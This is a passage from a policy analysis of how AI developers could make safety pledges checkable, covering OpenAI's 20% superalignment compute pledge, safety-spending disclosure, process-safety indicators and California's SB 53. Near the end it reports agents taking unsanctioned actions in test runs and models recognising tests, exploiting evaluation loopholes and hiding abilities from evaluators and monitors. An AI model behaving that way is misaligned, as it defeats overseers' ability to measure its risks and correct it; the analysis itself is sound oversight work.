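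Developers can therefore copy the climate model only for quantities with an obvious unit and endpoint, not for AI risk as a whole. It especially suits measures of how much a safeguard covers, where the endpoint is 100%. Examples are the share of internal models that outsiders have tested, the share of staff accounts with strong protection against theft, and the share of a company's platforms that have its filters switched on.

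### What AI developers could borrow

The base year transfers well. A developer should publish its starting position when it makes a pledge, so that outsiders can see how much of the promised improvement it had already made. For example, it could write:

> By 31 December 2026, outside testers had examined 30% of the models our staff use for AI research. They will have examined at least 65% by 30 June 2027 and 100% by 31 December 2027.

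The 65% figure is on a straight line between 30% and 100%. The developer would also need an equivalent of SBTi's recalculation rule, because it could raise the percentage by withdrawing untested models or changing its definition of a model. Even with such a rule, the pledge would not guarantee that the tests were good.

The first interval should be much shorter than in climate policy. Five years makes sense for a company that has to replace furnaces or ships, but not for AI developers, who expect their systems to change greatly within a year or two. An early target also lets outsiders see a result before the company has had much time to revise the pledge. Six months would probably be long enough for a target on testing or account security, though too short for a new data centre.

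A public register of lapsed pledges would be the most useful thing to borrow. METR and The Midas Project have already done part of this for the Seoul commitments by recording which companies had published a safety framework. A fuller register would list each pledge's original wording, date and current status. One status should be "no longer mentioned", because that was the largest group of unmet targets in the climate study.

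Such a register could also give undated pledges a default deadline, as SBTi did with its 24-month limit. If a developer promised to set thresholds for dangerous abilities but gave no date, the register would mark the promise as lapsed after a fixed period unless the developer had published the thresholds. xAI's August 2025 plan to add more thresholds would then have had a deadline even if xAI hadn't chosen one. A company could object that it never agreed to the default date, but it could avoid that date by setting its own.

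In the climate study, the press reported a failure only when the company had admitted it. The people who run the register should therefore ask every developer for a result on the day a pledge falls due, and publish which ones don't answer. A company would then gain much less by keeping quiet.

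## Input figures: disclosing money, staff and computing power spent on safety

A company can report the resources it puts into AI safety in dollars, full-time staff or hours of computing time, even though safety itself has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. Because a company controls its own budget, it can also promise a level of spending, though it can't promise that its research will succeed.

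Safety work also competes with commercial work for these resources. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time, so a company that delivers the chips it promised to safety research gives up computing time it could have sold.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", its name for the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. It promised the work a share of its "compute", the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but worded the promise in two ways. In the summary of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the problem within four years and was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the main text, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to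 date over the next four years".

In the first version, the four years are a deadline for the research. In the second, they seem to be the period over which OpenAI would use the chips, although they could also be the period over which it had arranged to receive them. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or also those under contract. It was also unclear which teams would get the chips, because OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

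Ten months later both of the team's leaders had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded what remained of it, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

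One of them told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the rest in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. Under the first reading, the team would get 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years. Under the second, it would get 5,000 chips for four years, or 20,000 chip-years. The third also comes to 20,000 chip-years if the team gets 2,000 chips for three years and 14,000 in the last. Because the 20% is based on the July 2023 total, the pledge becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grows. If OpenAI doubled its chips every year, the team would get only 2.5% of them at the start of the fourth year, even under the most generous reading.

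In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Most readers in 2023 would have expected far more. But the figure is consistent with the third reading, under which OpenAI could claim until July 2027 that most of the computing power was still to come. Disbanding the team doesn't prove a breach either, since other teams could use the chips.

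In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their wording omitted that the pledge was based on OpenAI's July 2023 total and was specifically for research on superintelligence. OpenAI replied nine days later that it would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

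That subject is broad enough to include making ChatGPT safer, which OpenAI had originally described as separate from the new team's work. The senators also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

With the same invented total of 100,000 chips, a checkable version of one of the cheaper readings might have been:

> From July 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will use at least 5,000 chips, or the equivalent in newer ones, for research on superintelligence alignment. It will publish the number within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

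The public would then have known by the end of October 2023 whether the researchers were getting their chips. The team still existed at that point, and its leaders could have used the published number in the next budget meeting.

### Proposals for a minimum

The most ambitious proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The fraction is a judgement about priorities, and it would be a very large sum for a leading developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of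 2026. A third of that is nearly $2 billion in six months, excluding salaries.

Williams and Freund make a more modest suggestion, that Anthropic set a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. They call this relatively low-cost, which seems right if Anthropic sets the minimum near its present level. The minimum would then have almost no effect until managers wanted to move people to a product.

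The minimum could apply to the whole Roadmap or to each goal. A minimum for the whole Roadmap would still have let Anthropic move resources from its secure research environment to other security work, as it said it did in May 2026. A published staff number would have helped outsiders judge whether the people had stayed in security. A minimum for each goal might have prevented the move, which may have been a mistake. A minimum for the whole Roadmap is better, with the figures for each goal published alongside the total.

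### Estimates from outside

Most of the recent pressure for disclosure has come from people who tried to work out the numbers themselves. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) asked four leading developers how many of their employees worked on safety. They declined to say, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The full column, also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives a total of 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

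The first three companies said the estimates were too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic objected that all its key teams did safety work and that the figure of 119 people "materially understates" its effort. Anthropic may well be right, since many engineers don't mention safety in their job titles. But Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows and people who took part in bug bounties, some of whom probably don't belong among the 11,000 employees.

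Publication counts are also unreliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but says Anthropic may just have begun to publicise its other work more. It also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's research. An earlier Georgetown University study, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research on the topic*, found that safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide, but noted that some safety research is never published as a paper.

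None of these estimates can show whether a particular company spends enough. But a company that thinks the figure of 119 is wrong could largely settle the dispute by publishing its own count and explaining whom it included.

### One company, three percentages

An explanation of what a safety spending figure includes matters as much as the figure itself. A hypothetical company might spend $6 billion a year, including $2 billion on research and development (R&D). Of the R&D budget, $100 million goes to research whose only purpose is safety, such as interpretability. Another $200 million goes to training its models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which makes them safer but also easier to sell. A further $300 million, outside the R&D budget, pays for cybersecurity and for staff who deal with customers' abuse of its products.

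| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Divided by R&D budget | Divided by all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research purely for safety | $100 million | 5% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus training with two purposes | $300 million | 15% | 5% |
| The same, plus cybersecurity and work on abuse | $600 million | 30% | 10% |

The company can report 5%, 15% or 30% without making up any spending. The 30% figure is the hardest to defend, because half of the spending it counts falls outside the budget it is divided by. The 5% figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean $100 million or $300 million depending on which budget is used. To reach the one-third share proposed in *Science*, the company would need another $567 million on the narrowest count and $67 million on the widest.

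Anthropic has published a similarly ambiguous figure. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, the company said in September 2026 that it devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. If that is a share of all its computing power, it comes to between $540 million and $1.07 billion in six months at the spending rate of the first half of 2026. If it is a share of only the computing power for training, research and internal use, it comes to about $360 million to $710 million. The highest of these estimates is about three times the lowest.

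A rise in safety spending wouldn't necessarily be good news. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time. If it gives them more work or finds them harder to trust, it will have to monitor them more, and its safety spending will rise because the risk has risen.

### What a reporting standard would have to fix

A standard should start by listing which activities count as safety work, including how to treat borderline cases. Cybersecurity is the most obvious one, since the same team may protect both model weights, which most definitions of AI safety cover, and the payroll system, which they don't. Having companies report spending in several categories, as in the table, would be better than making them agree on a single definition. Readers who care only about alignment could then ignore the other figures.

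The standard must also measure both parts of each fraction in the same way. Companies should report safety staff as a share of all staff, counting both in full-time equivalents, so that someone who works on safety one day a week counts as a fifth of a person. Computing power is harder to compare because chips differ greatly in speed. If the superalignment team got OpenAI's oldest hardware, a simple count of chips would have overstated its share. The standard should therefore convert chip-hours into the number of calculations the chips can perform in that time.

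For each period, a company should publish both the amount and the percentage. Suppose the invented company doubles its R&D budget to $4 billion and raises the $300 million in the second row to $480 million. Its safety spending would grow by 60%, but fall from 15% to 12% of R&D. If the company had to publish only one of these figures, it could choose the more flattering one. A company that changes what it counts should also recalculate the previous year's figure, much as companies with climate targets must recalculate their base year.

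An outside auditor should check the figures. They could do this from payroll records and logs of which team used which chips, without judging the quality of the research. Shared costs would be the difficult part. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for every kind of work and, as Tom's Hardware notes, hasn't explained how it divides the total among customers, research and the training of new models. Calculating a safety share would mean splitting at least one of those categories further, so the standard would have to make companies publish their method.

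### Money spent badly

Input figures count the resources spent on safety work even when the work is useless. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, and a spending report would have shown the same cost for them during that time. A larger budget wouldn't have revealed the failure unless some of it had paid for checks.

A small team can also achieve a great deal. Olson points out that Claude's Constitution had one main author, and that a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding. She is criticizing how little companies invest in the projects that bring them praise, but her examples also weaken the case for her own measure, headcount. Ranking groups by headcount would have placed the protein team among the least important in a workforce of about 4,000.

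Low figures are more informative than high ones, because a company that gives a problem no staff and no chips will almost certainly not solve it, while one that spends a billion dollars may or may not. Input figures are therefore better suited to setting minimums than to ranking companies. A company should also list what each large sum paid for, so that specialists can object if a third of the budget went on repeating an old test with a bigger model.

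### Research with two purposes

The superalignment plan would be hard to classify. OpenAI wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with vast amounts of computing power. Such a system could probably also help make models more capable. The company listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among its current alignment techniques, but this method also makes chatbots more useful to customers.

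Companies that may count all such work can claim much of their ordinary product development as safety spending. Excluding it gives no credit to a company that builds safety into its main training, and makes a rival with a separate but largely ignored safety department look better. This partly supports Anthropic's complaint about Olson's headcount. Companies could instead count a percentage of each project, but no auditor could check whether a project was 40% or 60% about safety.

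Reporting shared work on a separate line avoids the false precision. A company could put a project on that line if it would have funded the project without any safety benefit. Managers could still judge their own motives too favorably, but an auditor could compare their answer with the original funding proposal. If the proposal was mainly about winning customers, it would be hard to present the project as pure safety research.

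### The costs of fixing a share

The easiest way to reach a staffing target is to relabel existing teams. A company that has promised to put 10% of its staff on safety can raise its count by renaming its reliability team, without anyone doing different work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced what looks like a real shift. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, and that dozens of technical staff had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. But without the number already working on safety, or the total number of staff, readers can't calculate the share before or after. The projects include security work that protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public.

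In the same announcement, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay may cost the company far more than those employees' salaries, but it wouldn't appear in any input figure because lost income isn't spending.

A fixed share may also prove too high or too low. If a company must spend a third of its budget on safety before it has enough good researchers or ideas, it may spend the excess on expensive computing runs that teach it little. If AI agents later do most of its research, a third may be too small. A fixed share can even discourage efficiency, since a team that learns to monitor the same agents with half the chips would move the company further from its target. A company should therefore commit to publishing the figures indefinitely but set any minimum for only a year or two at a time.

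Companies may object that input figures would reveal their plans to competitors. A breakdown by project could do so, particularly for computing power, but figures for a few broad categories would reveal much less. Anthropic has already told investors that its computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in six months, so disclosing how much of that went on safety would reveal little more.

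## Leading and lagging indicators from process safety

A company can report what it spends on a safeguard without knowing whether the safeguard works. Oil and chemical companies have faced this problem for decades, because an explosion may be the first sign that an alarm or valve has failed. They use two kinds of measure to detect problems earlier. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as leaks and fires. Leading indicators track whether safeguards are in place and working, such as the share of alarms that passed their latest test.

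Leading and lagging indicators belong to process safety, a field that aims to prevent and control releases of hazardous materials or energy. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) distinguishes process safety from personal safety, which covers slips, trips and falls. A company can be good at one and bad at the other, because handrails and helmets protect workers but don't stop a tank from overflowing.

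### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, staff restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

On the board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel, as quoted by CBS News, said BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rate before the explosion and had mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents, which have different causes from explosions, so the rate BP's managers were watching could improve while the risk of an explosion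 grew.

BP could have followed other signs. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the refinery, and it had released hazardous material many times, according to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). The CSB report cites a 2003 audit that called the condition of the site's infrastructure and assets "poor", and a key risk for 2005, "Texas City kills someone". The board also found that OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

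A long period without an explosion would not have been much more reassuring. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that the absence of accidents doesn't necessarily mean all is well, and can make people complacent while their safeguards deteriorate. AI developers should heed this warning because most of the disasters their safety frameworks address have not happened yet.

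### Four tiers of events

The Baker Panel and the CSB both called for better measures across the industry. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published common definitions in 2007, and API turned them into a standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010. The standard, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples in the table follow CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), except for the cost of the Tier 2 fire, which is invented.

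| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | 1,400 kg of petrol leaks from a pipe within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak starts a fire that does $20,000 of damage |
| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards, including near misses | A relief valve, which should let out excess pressure, fails a bench test |
| 4 | The performance of staff and management systems | Observers check whether workers follow procedures |

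A release belongs in Tier 1 if it causes harm such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, an official evacuation of the community, or a fire or explosion that directly costs the company at least $100,000. A release can also qualify by its amount alone. The threshold is lower for more harmful substances, at 5 kg in an hour for the most toxic gases and 2,000 kg for some less dangerous liquids.

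Such exact rules let two people classify the same leak the same way, but produce odd results at the boundaries. If the 1,400 kg of petrol in the table seeped into the soil over two weeks, the leak would fall outside both top tiers because too little would escape in any one hour. The company could still record it in Tier 3.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 suitable for internal use at each site, so the public learns mostly about failures that have already done damage. CCPS explains that Tiers 3 and 4 depend too much on the particular plant to allow comparisons between companies, though a plant may report its Tier 3 figures locally.

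### Calculating a rate

A large refinery will usually have more incidents than a small one, so companies divide the number of events by the hours that people worked:

Tier 1 event rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total work hours) × 200,000

A hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks would work 200,000 hours, so the result is roughly the number of events per hundred full-time workers per year. Suppose a refinery has 1,500 workers, including contractors, who each work 2,000 hours a year. If it has three Tier 1 events, its rate is:

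(3 ÷ 3,000,000) × 200,000 = 0.2

Companies may multiply by 1,000,000 instead, which would give a rate of 1.0 for the same record. A pledge to keep the rate below 0.5 would therefore mean little unless the company stated the multiplier.

API chose work hours because companies already record them, they bear some relation to harm, and they suit many kinds of plant. It excludes hours worked on major construction projects. If the refinery in the example counted a million hours of construction work, its rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.15 without any change in how it handled dangerous materials.

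The basic rate counts a small fire and a fatal explosion as one event each. To distinguish them, CCPS describes a severity score that gives an event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, such as harm to people and direct cost. The deaths of two workers already score the maximum of 27 points for harm to people, so two hundred deaths would score the same. This ceiling may be tolerable for refineries, but a severity score for AI would need more levels at the top, because AI developers' frameworks deal with attacks that could kill thousands.

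### Two indicators for each safeguard

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), took a different approach in *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), a guide it produced with the Chemical Industries Association. The guide starts from a company's safeguards and gives each important one both a leading and a lagging indicator, which HSE calls "dual assurance".

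A company first works out what could go wrong and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. For each safeguard, it describes the result it wants and chooses a lagging indicator that shows when the safeguard has failed to achieve it. It then identifies the actions the safeguard most depends on, chooses a leading indicator to check them, and sets a tolerance beyond which somebody has to act. HSE prefers a few well-chosen indicators and expects senior managers to help develop them.

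For example, a company might rely on an alarm to stop a storage tank from overflowing. The lagging indicator could be the number of times the liquid rose above the safe level without setting off the alarm. The leading indicator could be the share of alarm tests completed on time and passed, with a tolerance of 98%. If the share fell to 95%, a manager would have to find out why, even if no tank had overflowed.

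The two numbers are most useful when one looks good and the other looks bad. If the alarms pass every test but tanks still overfill, the tests are probably checking the wrong thing. If staff have stopped testing the alarms but no tank has overfilled, the company may have been lucky. HSE notes that it is often a matter of chance whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe.

HSE sees indicators as an addition to audits, which may be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline or may check only that the right systems exist. A company could pass its yearly audit in January and lose an important safeguard in February. A weekly indicator would reveal the loss much sooner than the next audit if it measured that safeguard.

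### Disputes over the two labels

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, started a debate about these terms in the journal *Safety Science* in 2009. He argued that both the Baker Panel and HSE used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. He thought the label mattered much less than whether an indicator shows how well the safeguards are working.

The relief valve in the table is hard to classify. HSE would treat a failed bench test as leading, because staff discovered the weakness in a routine check. CCPS lists the same failure as a near miss. It says near misses could count as lagging, since something has already gone wrong, but that many companies use them as a substitute for leading indicators. It calls the line between leading and lagging in the two lower tiers "indistinct". Even a Tier 2 fire, which is plainly a failure, can serve as a leading indicator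 of a Tier 1 explosion.

Hopkins seems right that the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter less than the safeguards. An event can be a lagging indicator of one harm and a leading indicator of a worse one, so the terms are clear only if the company says which harm it means. The terms are still a useful reminder to look for failures before anyone gets hurt. A developer that promises to publish "leading safety indicators" has promised very little until it names the safeguards and says how it will check them.

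Another dispute is whether small failures predict large ones. CCPS says companies can use near-miss data to help predict and prevent serious incidents. The Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) is more cautious. It considers it vital to track leading and lagging indicators because they can indicate developing problems, but says that lagging indicators won't necessarily predict future accidents and that leading indicators don't predict the future either.

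Small failures are most likely to predict large ones when both involve the same safeguard. A relief valve that sticks on the test bench could also stick in an emergency, but a worker's fall from a ladder is evidence of almost nothing about the valve. CCPS therefore excludes such falls from its process safety figures unless something like a chemical release caused them. This is also why BP's injury rate was so misleading.

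Testing statistically whether near misses predict Tier 1 events takes a lot of data. Suppose 50 plants with many near misses each have a 20% chance of a Tier 1 event in a year, while 50 plants with few near misses each have a 10% chance. On average, the first group would have ten events a year and the second five. But a gap that large would appear about one year in five even if near misses had no connection to Tier 1 events. Frontier AI developers are far fewer than refineries, so they can't wait for this kind of proof and will have to choose indicators mainly by working out how each safeguard could fail.

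### Risk indicators and control indicators

Refineries know roughly how dangerous their materials are, and that danger stays about the same from year to year. AI developers have to measure both their safeguards and the danger itself, which changes with each model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes separate indicators for the danger and the safeguards.

A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of danger. The most important one is what a model can do, measured for instance by a test of how much it can help someone build biological weapons. Other risk indicators track events outside the company, such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, for instance by the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops.

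Stelling and colleagues describe the two as an if-then pair: if the danger reaches one threshold, the safeguards must reach another. This is stricter than many if-then commitments in existing frameworks because a control threshold specifies how well the safeguards must perform. Without one, a company can keep a promise to "add stronger filters" by adding ones that work poorly. If the company can't reach the control threshold, its framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it can.

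The company should derive both thresholds from its risk tolerance, the greatest risk that it is willing to accept. It breaks a disaster down into steps and estimates the probability of each. Take a simplified case with invented numbers, in which the company expects 20 serious attempts a year to use its model for a biological attack. If an attempt gets past the filters, there is a 0.5% chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one. The company tolerates no more than 0.001 such attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. If the filters miss 1% of the attempts, the expected number is:

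20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001 attacks a year

The filters must therefore stop at least 99% of serious attempts. If the next model is twice as helpful, the final probability rises to 1% and the filters may miss only 0.5% of attempts. If the number of attempts also doubles, they may miss only 0.25%. A filter that still stopped 99% of attempts would then allow four times the tolerated risk.

The inputs are unreliable. Nobody can count the people who would attempt such an attack, and if the company underestimates their number by a factor of ten, the real risk is ten times its estimate. Stelling and colleagues want the thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Even poor estimates have some value if the company publishes them, because biologists or security experts could then dispute specific numbers.

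### Four tiers for AI developers

The table below shows roughly how the tiers of the refinery standard could apply to AI. The last column gives examples of what companies and evaluators have already published.

| Tier | Possible AI measure | Already published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe harm to which a model contributed substantially, or the theft of a highly dangerous model's weights | Companies' analyses of individual cyberattacks, where the harm was severe |
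| 2 | Lesser harm that the safeguards should have prevented, such as a fraud against one person | Documented cases, but limited systematic data |
| 3 | Safeguards that failed or were off without known harm, and actions that an AI agent took without permission | Anthropic's account of its filter failure; the UK AI Security Institute's count of unsanctioned actions |
| 4 | Regular checks of safeguards, such as the share of platforms on which the filters pass a daily test | Anthropic's comparison of its automated red-teaming with its bug bounties |

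Information on the top two tiers is patchy. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyberattacks. They also find that AI use for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Nobody can calculate a rate from a collection of cases, because the number of other cases and the amount of model use are unknown. SB 53 and some other laws now require companies to report certain serious incidents, which may provide more data for these tiers.

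Developers would also need an equivalent of the refinery standard's threshold quantities. The theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon belongs in Tier 1, while the theft of an old model that anyone can already download may not belong in any tier. Developers could set the thresholds by capability, much as API sets them by toxicity, and an outside body should classify doubtful cases.

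Unlike oil companies, AI developers should also publish their Tier 3 and 4 figures. If they published only Tiers 1 and 2, most would report zero severe events year after year, and readers would learn almost nothing about their safeguards. Tier 3 and 4 figures would be hard to compare between companies, but readers could follow each company's figures over time.

Anthropic's filter failure on its contractors' platforms shows why a safeguard needs two indicators. A natural lagging indicator would have been the number of alerts, but the same fault stopped the system from logging them, so the count would have looked excellent. A daily test message on every platform would have revealed the failure on the first day. A developer could make the check into a pledge:

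> From 1 January 2027, the company will send each platform that uses its models a harmless daily test message that a working filter must block. Each month it will publish the share of these messages that the filters blocked, and it will explain any failure that lasted more than 24 hours.

The check would be cheap to run and would produce evidence every day. It wouldn't show whether the filters can stop a skilled attacker; testing that requires red-teaming. The company would also have to include every platform, because a list that left out the contractors would have missed the failure the check is meant to catch.

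### Rates from conversations and test runs

Anthropic's search of nearly 133 million old exchanges on those platforms flagged 1,197, or about nine per million. Of these, 62 came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, or about 0.5 per million, and none of the 62 was clearly worrying misuse. The rough rate is therefore nine, 0.5 or zero per million, depending on what counts as an event. All three figures also depend on how many dangerous exchanges the searching model missed.

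Work hours would be a poor denominator for AI, because a handful of employees can run a service with millions of users. The number of conversations would work better for chatbots. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, so their denominator should be something like the number of tasks or hours of operation, since an agent that works all night has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers a single question.

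The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides an example with runs as the denominator. In a 2026 test, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning things that the AI did without authorisation, in 10 of 122 runs. This gives two rates:

- Share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action: 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%
- Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs: (19 ÷ 122) × 100 = 15.6

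The rate based on runs is better for estimating how often something goes wrong. The rate based on actions also reflects how often the AI repeated the behaviour, but a single run with many small violations could dominate it. A company should say which rate it is using, because switching from actions to runs could nearly halve its headline figure.

Neither rate is precise. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of affected runs would be about 4.5% to 14%. A later model with a measured rate of 6% might be no better than this one, so the evaluators would need many more runs to show an improvement.

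The figures also don't measure how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use, so the 8.2% rate can't be applied to the tasks that a company's agents carry out for customers. Evaluators choose the tasks, tools and instructions, often to create opportunities for the behaviour they want to study. Customers' tasks may offer fewer or different opportunities, and a commercial product may have different safeguards. The test can still show that a model is capable of such behaviour, and evaluators can compare two models by running the same tasks under the same conditions.

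### Goodhart's law and under-reporting

A measure often stops measuring well once people make it a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. If a refinery manager's bonus depends on a low incident count, the manager can earn it by preventing incidents or by recording fewer of them.

Some process safety reporting rules make it harder to understate the severity of an injury. An injury from a release moves from Tier 2 to Tier 1 if it leaves the worker unfit for work on any later day. A manager could try to avoid this by assigning the worker to desk work, so API leaves the decision about fitness to a doctor or other licensed health professional. API also counts weekends and holidays, so an injury on a Friday is still Tier 1 if the worker is unfit for work on Saturday but has recovered by Monday.

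Near misses are easier to hide, because often only the people involved know about them. The CSB report lists the lack of a reporting culture among the problems at BP, and the board asked the company's senior executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators. According to CCPS, companies that start a near-miss programme often see more reports at first, which it considers a good sign that staff have become more alert. A target for fewer near misses would penalise companies for this improvement.

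An AI developer should therefore avoid promising to reduce its Tier 3 count. A pledge to disclose every safeguard failure within 30 days would be better, because it doesn't give staff a reason to keep failures out of the count. Targets are safer in Tier 4, where the developer controls the work, although it could still make its tests too easy. The developer could also pair measures so that gaming one worsens the other. For example, a filter can stop 100% of dangerous requests by blocking everything, but also reporting how many harmless requests it blocks would reveal this.

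An auditor could plant failures to estimate how many real ones go unreported. Suppose the auditor secretly disables 20 filters on test systems and the company's staff report 15 of them, or 75%. If the staff also reported 30 real failures that year, the true number may be about 40, because 30 is 75% of 40. This assumes real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones, which is doubtful when the same fault disables the alarm. The estimate would still be much better than assuming the staff had found every failure.

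### Limits of the comparison

Refineries have had enough fires and leaks for analysts to calculate rates and debate trends, but severe AI incidents are too few and too varied for this. Even ten years without a disaster would not rule out a very high risk with much confidence. An AI developer with a 26% chance of a catastrophe every year would still have about a 5% chance of getting through a decade without one.

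Process safety also improved partly because companies learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, since some possible harms are irreversible or global. A developer needs to find the weaknesses in its safeguards before the first accident that causes such harm, which is another reason to prioritize the lower tiers.

Comparisons over time are harder too. A refinery may use the same tower for decades, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times in one year. If the rate of unsanctioned actions falls from 8% to 4%, the new model may be better behaved, or the company may have given it easier work. One remedy is to run the old tests on the new model and publish both models' results before introducing new tests, though this works only until the old tests go out of date.

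The most serious difference is that an AI model, unlike a valve, can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Goodhart's law then applies to the model as well as to the company's managers, because a model could get a better score by recognising the test even if everyone at the company wanted an honest result. This particularly affects risk indicators, because a model that hides an ability will stay below the threshold that should trigger stronger safeguards. Campos and colleagues expect that capability tests will no longer be enough to show that a model is safe once its dangerous capabilities pass a certain level.

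A developer could partly check for this by measuring the same behaviour in tests and in real use. If agents took unsanctioned actions in 1% of test runs but in 5% of similar tasks for customers, the developer should stop relying on the test. The comparison only works for behaviour that the developer's monitoring can detect, so a model that deceived both the evaluators and the monitors would still look safe.

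## California's SB 53 and the duty to publish a framework

AI developers can mostly choose whether to publish figures about their safeguards, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires some safety disclosures. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8.

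### Who has to comply

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

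Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework, and the penalty clause applies only to them. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a start-up with revenues of $400 million could train one of the world's most capable models and neglect these duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

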